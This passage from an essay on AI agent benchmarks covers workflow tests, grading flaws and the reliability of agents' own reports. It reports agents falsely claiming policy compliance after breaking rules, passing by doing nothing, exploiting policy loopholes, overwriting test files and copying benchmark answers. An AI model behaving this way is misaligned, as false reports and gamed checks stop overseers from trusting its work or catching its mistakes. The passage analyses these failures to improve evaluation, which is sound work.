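The "tool usage" label covers malformed requests, failed lookups, and actions that the shop's software refused because some condition wasn't met. A working agent will meet such errors regularly, and it is faulted for neither finding another way nor stopping. The label should not include crashes of the test system itself, since the software in the published version of the benchmark reports infrastructure failures separately, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

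The share of failures that come from tool errors is highest for some of the strongest models, at 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Opus 5, because these models make fewer errors of other kinds. The higher share doesn't mean that they handle tools worse than weaker models do. Tool errors lead to failure in about 32% of all attempts for Opus 5, 40% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for o3-pro, an older OpenAI model.

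Wrong updates show more improvement when converted the same way to a share of all attempts. They account for 27.8% of o3-pro's failures, or about 22% of all its attempts, compared with 2.0% of Opus 5's failures, or 0.7% of its attempts. On these tasks, at least, the best models now rarely complete a valid action that leaves the wrong records.

Each failed attempt gets only one label, and Li and colleagues describe the labels as diagnostics, not causes. An attempt might contain an unrecovered error on a minor lookup but fail because the agent misread a policy. Comparing how often such errors occur in successful attempts would better show how much harm they do. The label for incomplete replies, which applies to 24.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures, needs similar care. The final message doesn't affect the verdict in most of the tasks, so the records in those failures must usually have been wrong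 as well.

A constraint test can include an error message and ask what to do next, and a model that can't interpret the error will fail. But a prompt that ends with an error draws attention to it. In a live run, the error may be one of several results, and the agent has its own plan to continue. A large part of what ThinkingBox measures is whether the agent notices that its plan has stopped working.

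### A nine-hour workday

HANDBOOK.md and ThinkingBox both give the agent one job at a time. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports results for whole workdays, each lasting nine simulated hours. The benchmark has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook. Each handbook runs to 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

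The agent handles routine requests as they arrive while running a project that involves several departments. Only its colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so it has to ask them for things, do other work while it waits, and return to the project when they answer. Programs check the business results, the time limits and a list of prohibited actions. The agent passes the day only if it has met every responsibility and done nothing prohibited.

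In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models, 13 passed fewer than 20%. With so few days, the top two scores each have a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, so the order of those two models is uncertain, but both clearly did better than most of the others.

Comparing Fable 5.2's 69.6% with Fable 5's 36.2% on HANDBOOK.md does not show that the newer model is twice as good at following company rules. A nine-hour day sounds harder than a single job, but the scores also depend on how obscure the rules are, how many checks there are and how strictly each one is applied.

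ORGWorld adds time. Suppose a manager at the refund shop is in a meeting until two o'clock, and a customer's return has to go through by three. The agent must request approval in the morning, answer other customers, notice when the manager replies and finish the return before the deadline. A constraint test could give the model a description of the situation at two o'clock and have it pick the most urgent task. The model would probably pick the return, but that answer is no evidence that it would have sent the request in the morning or checked for a reply with six other conversations open.

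An agent that forgot the return would have failed to recall the rule when it mattered, rather than misunderstood it or chosen to break it. An all-or-nothing score can't distinguish this from other failures. A failed day might include a missed deadline, an unfinished project or a prohibited action, and each would need a different fix.

### When agents report on their own work

The fourth pattern in HANDBOOK.md is a false claim of compliance after a mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the insurer a request based on an expired lab result, then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". GPT-5.5 presented the unauthorized dismissal as the completion of steps that the handbook required. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed trajectory ended with a confident statement of compliance, often citing the sections that the agent had broken.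 They call the agent's own report the least reliable part of the trajectory.

A false report is especially hard for a constraint test to catch, because the test grades only the report's text. Gemini's report would pass a program that checked whether it covers every case, cites the handbook and states whether the agent complied. An honest report that said "I did not open the lab file" might score lower.

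For someone who relies on these reports, the important question is how often the agent also claims compliance when it has succeeded. If p is the share of jobs that an agent completes correctly, and it reports compliance in a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures, then the probability that a job with such a report is really correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Fable 5 completes 36.2% of its jobs on HANDBOOK.md. If an agent with that completion rate reported compliance after every success and 95% of its failures, a manager who read such a report should raise their confidence that the job was completed from 36.2% to 37.4%. If the agent admitted half of its failures, the manager's confidence should rise to 53% after a report of compliance. The 95% only illustrates "nearly every", since Panavas and colleagues don't give a rate.

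*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 software development assignments in which a coding agent must gather requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and from workplace records before it writes the software. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests. At that rate, if a report lists ten requirements as complete and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%.

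SWE-CoWork also includes something close to a constraint version of its task, in which two of the models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, received all the requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests for new behavior, but the share of assignments they completed in full didn't change. Finding out what colleagues wanted was therefore one difficulty, but removing it wasn't enough for the models to complete more assignments.

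These reports can be false for different reasons. A coding agent may mistakenly report that its program works because it never ran the right test. Gemini had no basis for its claim because it hadn't opened the file. GPT-5.5 had received evidence against its claim in at least one attempt. None of this establishes an intention to deceive, and a manager couldn't tell from the three reports why each was false.

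False reports also weaken human review, the usual safeguard for agents at work. A manager at the refund shop who reads "all refunds above $500 had approval" at the end of each day is checking the agent's text, much as IFEval does. Opus 4.8 sent the finance controller nearly the same message about the $7,500 item. This gave the controller, who was best placed to catch the mistake, a reason not to check.

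Asking the agent to cite the relevant rule doesn't help much, since the false reports in HANDBOOK.md already cited it. The shop would do better to require a reference to a record that a program can look up, such as the number of the approval message. With that requirement, GPT-5.5 would have had no authorization to cite for the dismissal, Gemini's lab file would have shown September 29, and a lookup of the account behind the $7,500 approval would have shown that it belonged to a junior analyst.

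## How far a workflow score can be trusted

An agent's reports are easier to trust when it has to provide a record that a program can look up. A workflow test's score also needs checking, because many parts of the test can go wrong, including its tools, answer key, simulated user and harness. Researchers have found errors in all of these, many of them in τ-bench.

### Passing after breaking the rules

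Final-state grading passed the agent that cancelled the $80 order without looking it up. Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which Cao and colleagues published in March 2026, estimates how often agents pass τ-bench tasks while breaking a rule or misinforming the customer.

They ran three models on every task four times. GPT-5 then read each transcript alongside the policy and the expected answer. An attempt counted as a success only if

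U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

equalled 1. U is τ-bench's own verdict. The next four factors check the agent's actions and statements against the policy and the log of its tool calls. The last two cover whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. As in ThinkingBox's verdict, a single zero fails the attempt.

| Model and service desk | τ-bench success | Success after the checks | Successes disqualified | Pass^4 before | Pass^4 after |
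|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral beat Kimi on τ-bench's retail score but fell behind it once broken rules counted.

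False alarms by the judge explain little of this. Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the disqualified airline successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's, which would lower GPT-5's 27% to about 25%. But they read only the disqualified attempts, so they couldn't find violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 judged its own transcripts as well as the other models', and it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, so its lead could be too large.

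The disqualified attempts also vary a lot in seriousness. In Mistral's airline cases, 55% of the violations were false statements about the policy or the data, such as wrong refund totals and invented flight details, and 24% were policy breaches. For GPT-5, policy breaches were the largest group, at 35%. The formula counts a forbidden refund and an unanswered question equally, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

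This is a good argument against relying on final-state grading alone. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes τ-bench for overlooking policy violations. The violations are a much weaker argument for going back to constraint tests, because the evidence for them came from the trajectories. A constraint test has no tool results to check an agent's claims against.

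### Passing by doing nothing

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent returning empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35.2% GPT-4o scored in 2024.

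Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That is true of the idle agent, but an agent that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses deserves to pass. The score doesn't distinguish between the two. An airline score of 40% could come from an agent that handles many kinds of request moderately well or from one that does almost nothing, and a reader would need the results for each task to tell which.

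Test writers can keep an agent from passing by doing nothing. Li and colleagues required the checks on every ThinkingBox task to reject such an agent. The refund shop could do the same by having its agent record each refusal, with the reason, on the customer's support ticket, since an idle agent would leave no such record.

### Failing a result the author didn't expect

Grading the procedure can lead to the opposite error, where an agent fails despite taking a valid route. CCR-Bench might have this problem because it requires exact execution. The milestones used by Lu and colleagues reduce that risk.

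It's harder to grade an attempt when the agent and the test's author disagree about what the policy permits. In some of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin changes, and that it allowed flight changes for tickets in other cabins. So it upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight.

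Anthropic's system card for the model has a section on these loopholes. According to the passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the grader expected an outright refusal, so this behavior lowered the model's score. The model did this without being told to look for loopholes, and the behavior persisted across several checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

A stricter or looser view of the agent's route wouldn't have settled this case, because the grader's objection was to the result.

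It is debatable whether Claude should have passed. Anthropic called the behavior creative problem solving in its announcement, and the customer got the flight they wanted. But the airline presumably forbade changes to cheap tickets so that customers would buy more expensive ones. A refund agent that split $620 into two payments of $310 to avoid the $500 rule would also be following the rule's wording, but few shops would accept that.

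When Anthropic reworded the policy to state that its purpose was to block every route to a change, the model stopped using the loophole. The failed attempts were therefore evidence more of an unclear policy than of a model that couldn't follow one. A test's author can state the rule's purpose, as Anthropic did, or accept both outcomes. In their checklist for benchmark writers, Zhu and colleagues say that the answer key should include every final state a successful attempt could reach.

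### Faulty tasks

Sometimes the task is simply wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25:

- In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the agent had no permission to cancel.
- In eight, the simulated user's instructions were ambiguous, so the conversation could go in a direction that the answer key didn't allow.
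- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was at fault. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Across 13 agents, Kirgis and colleagues found an average pass^5 of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. They conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' ability by nearly half.

The arithmetic shows where the increase comes from. If the average over two equal halves is 20.8% and one half averages 40.0%, the other must average

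2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%.

Agents almost never completed the faulty tasks five times in a row, as one would expect if correct attempts were scored as failures. But Kirgis and colleagues removed these tasks without repairing and rerunning them, so nobody knows how agents would do on working versions. The search also began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed. Removing tasks chosen partly for their low scores would raise the average even if a few of them were sound but difficult. Given the specific errors the team lists, this selection probably doesn't explain most of the increase, but 40.0% is still better read as a score on a different, smaller test than as a correction of the old score.

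The automated part of the search covered only failed runs, so it could not find tasks that agents passed but should have failed. It wouldn't have caught the idle agent, for instance. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated user pushes for something the policy forbids, so refusals may make up an even larger share of the cleaned-up test than of the original.

A team at Amazon AGI had already reviewed the same tasks and flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance, but disagreed about whether the other nine were fair. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught over 90% of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues identified, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. With that many false positives, a language model can pick out tasks for a person to inspect but shouldn't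 decide which ones to delete.

τ-bench isn't unusual. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points. Faults can therefore push a score in either direction.

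Kirgis and colleagues support building better tests, but argue that someone also has to read the trajectories, because no test author can anticipate every shortcut or misunderstanding. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example in which the researchers used logs from 40 hacking challenges to check whether the evaluation had worked as intended.

Reading thousands of long trajectories may require a language model, whose judgments would then need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one kind of behavior in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that it costs less than running more attempts. Their results partly support this. The models missed few faults, but the team still needed people to throw out the false alarms.

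### The simulated customer

A simulated user can invent facts. If the refund shop's simulated customer says that a manager has already approved the refund, but the task includes no such approval, the agent is working on a different problem from the one the grader will score.

Li and colleagues audited 19,390 follow-up messages from ThinkingBox's simulated user. Two language models judged whether each message contained a contradiction, or an unsupported claim that could change what the agent should do, and debated the cases where they disagreed. They flagged 6.33% of the messages.

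Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages without knowing which were which. One confirmed only 50% of the flags and the other 53%, but both agreed that none of the unflagged messages should have been flagged. The true rate is therefore probably nearer 3% than 6%, though with only 60 unflagged messages reviewed, the judges could have missed a few percent more. The audit also checks each message only against the conversation so far, so when the simulated user repeats something it made up earlier, the repetition counts as supported.

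An error rate of 3% matters mainly because it wasn't the same for every agent. The share of flagged messages ranged from 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.88% with GPT-5.2. It was 1.71% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.35% for GPT-5.4, whose overall scores are only about a point apart. Agents that ask for details missing from the simulated user's notes may prompt more inventions. These differences are a good reason not to read much into a one-point gap, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5.4's score should be different, because the human reviewers didn't check the rates for individual agents and an invented detail doesn't always change the verdict.

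Simulated users can also end a conversation too early. On τ-bench, Cao and colleagues found conversations in which the customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these attempts still passed by accident.

Even a simulated user that works as designed may be easier to deal with than a real customer. ThinkingBox's simulated user always cooperates, never misremembers a fact and never changes its goal, whereas real customers argue. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent gave in to the pushy customers in τ-bench tasks and broke the policy. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly the same pass^5. A shop that expected many pushy customers would need that figure reported separately from pass^5.

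A fixed script would avoid the simulated user's inventions but introduce another bias. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations in which a user's requirements build up or change over several turns. Models passed 36.5% of a sample of cases when the simulated user reacted to their answers, and 43.5% when a script gave the same information in fixed wording. The script made the test easier, probably because it stated the requirements more plainly.

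Recorded user messages were worse. Chen and colleagues took cases that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the second model the user messages from the first model's conversation. This turned 45.8% of the failures into passes. When they gave the first model the messages from the second model's conversation, 54.2% of the passes became failures. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict only 3.6% of the time. The user's messages evidently depended on the model they were responding to, so a recording that looks neutral can favor models that behave like the one recorded.

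Chen and colleagues also tried two other language models as the simulated user, which changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. This suggests that large differences between models are fairly trustworthy, but the order in the middle of the ranking is less so, because three of the nine models there scored within a point of each other.

### The software around the model

An agent's score belongs to the model and its harness together, as the memoryless policy that scored perfectly behind a gate showed. To compare models, researchers therefore need to hold the harness constant, and they often haven't. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked at earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. (They call this software a "scaffold".)

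One evaluation included 21,730 runs with nine models across nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, though not every model attempted every benchmark. Its software starts runs on hundreds of machines at once and records every call to a model. The records revealed behavior that wasn't visible in the scores. Some agents searched the web for the benchmark and copied its answers, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card.

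One of the harnesses also gave agents some of the answers, because the worked examples it showed them before each τ-bench airline task included some from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this through automated log analysis, after they had paid for the runs, and excluded the results. The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page dates the removal of these results to December 8, 2025.

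The model can change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an online service without notice, and that services offering many companies' models may supply a compressed version under the same name. A change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses. Reasoning settings also matter, and more reasoning unexpectedly reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. So two teams could report different scores for nominally the same agent without either making a mistake.

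### What each kind of test is good for

Constraint tests avoid many of these problems by leaving out the parts that cause them, but this also leaves out much of an agent's work.

| | Constraint test | Workflow test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One response per prompt, which a program can often grade | Many calls to the model per attempt, plus an environment to build and maintain |
| Repeatability | The prompts stay the same, and a program always gives the same text the same verdict | Simulated users, websites and tools can behave differently from one attempt to the next |
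| Finding the cause of a failure | Fairly easy, since the failed check identifies the rule and there are few other suspects | Hard from the score alone, and often hard even with the trajectory |
| Closeness to real work | Close for writing tasks whose requirements fit in a prompt | Closer for agents, though the records are artificial and the users usually cooperative |

A workflow benchmark costs much more to run than a static one such as IFEval. The leaderboard's runs averaged about $1.84 each. At that price, giving one model 20 attempts at each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks would cost nearly $19,000. The actual cost would depend on the model, but much of it comes from processing the policy, the tool descriptions and the history again each time the agent acts. In an average retail attempt on ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra processed about 154,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 12 or 13 calls,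 while an IFEval prompt is about 40 words long.

The shop could run its 50 short prompts about approvals after every change to the agent's instructions, and save the full refund workflow, which takes more resources to run, for choosing a model or releasing a new version.

Workflow scores aren't forecasts of success at work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, often over code quality or the project's standards. Li and colleagues based ThinkingBox on confidential business cases but don't claim that its tasks are a representative sample. A shop should expect a different success rate with its own policy and customers.

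### What a workflow report should contain

Many of these problems are manageable if a report gives readers enough information to notice them. For the refund agent, a useful report would include:

- the starting records for each task, the policy, the tools and the simulated user's instructions, so that others can check whether the task is fair
- the share of attempts that left the correct records, the share that also followed the required procedure, and the kinds of violation in the rest
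- the score of an agent that does nothing
- pass@1 and pass^k from repeated attempts at every task
- the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the date and the harness, including any gate that can block an action
- a margin of error
- the trajectories, with the grader's verdict on each check.

Reporting both kinds of grading separately matters because readers couldn't tell from one combined score whether an agent paid the wrong amount or paid the right amount without approval. The shop might fix wrong amounts with a better calculator and missing approvals with a gate that blocks unapproved payments.

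The margin of error needs some care, because running more attempts at the same tasks does surprisingly little to reduce it. For M tasks with N attempts each, the standard error of the average success rate is

√((B + W/N) / M),

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term. From Li and colleagues' published figures, B is about 0.18 and W about 0.04 for Claude Opus 5 on ThinkingBox. With 507 tasks, going from one attempt per task to 20 narrows the 95% margin only from about 4.1 points to 3.7. Repeated attempts are still necessary to measure consistency, but they can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

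With the same variances and 20 attempts per task, the margin would be about 12 points for a 50-task test and about 17 for a 25-task test, which is the size of τ-bench's airline set without its faulty tasks. If two agents attempt the same tasks, taking the difference between their scores on each task gives a more precise comparison, since both face the same easy and hard cases. Even so, the shop would usually learn more from writing another 50 refund tasks than from running the existing ones another 20 times.

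Publishing trajectories can reveal the answers, and Kapoor and colleagues' agents had already looked up answers online. Trajectories from a real business may also contain customers' details or trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. The shop could publish a few complete refund trajectories from tasks it no longer uses and let an outside reviewer read the others.
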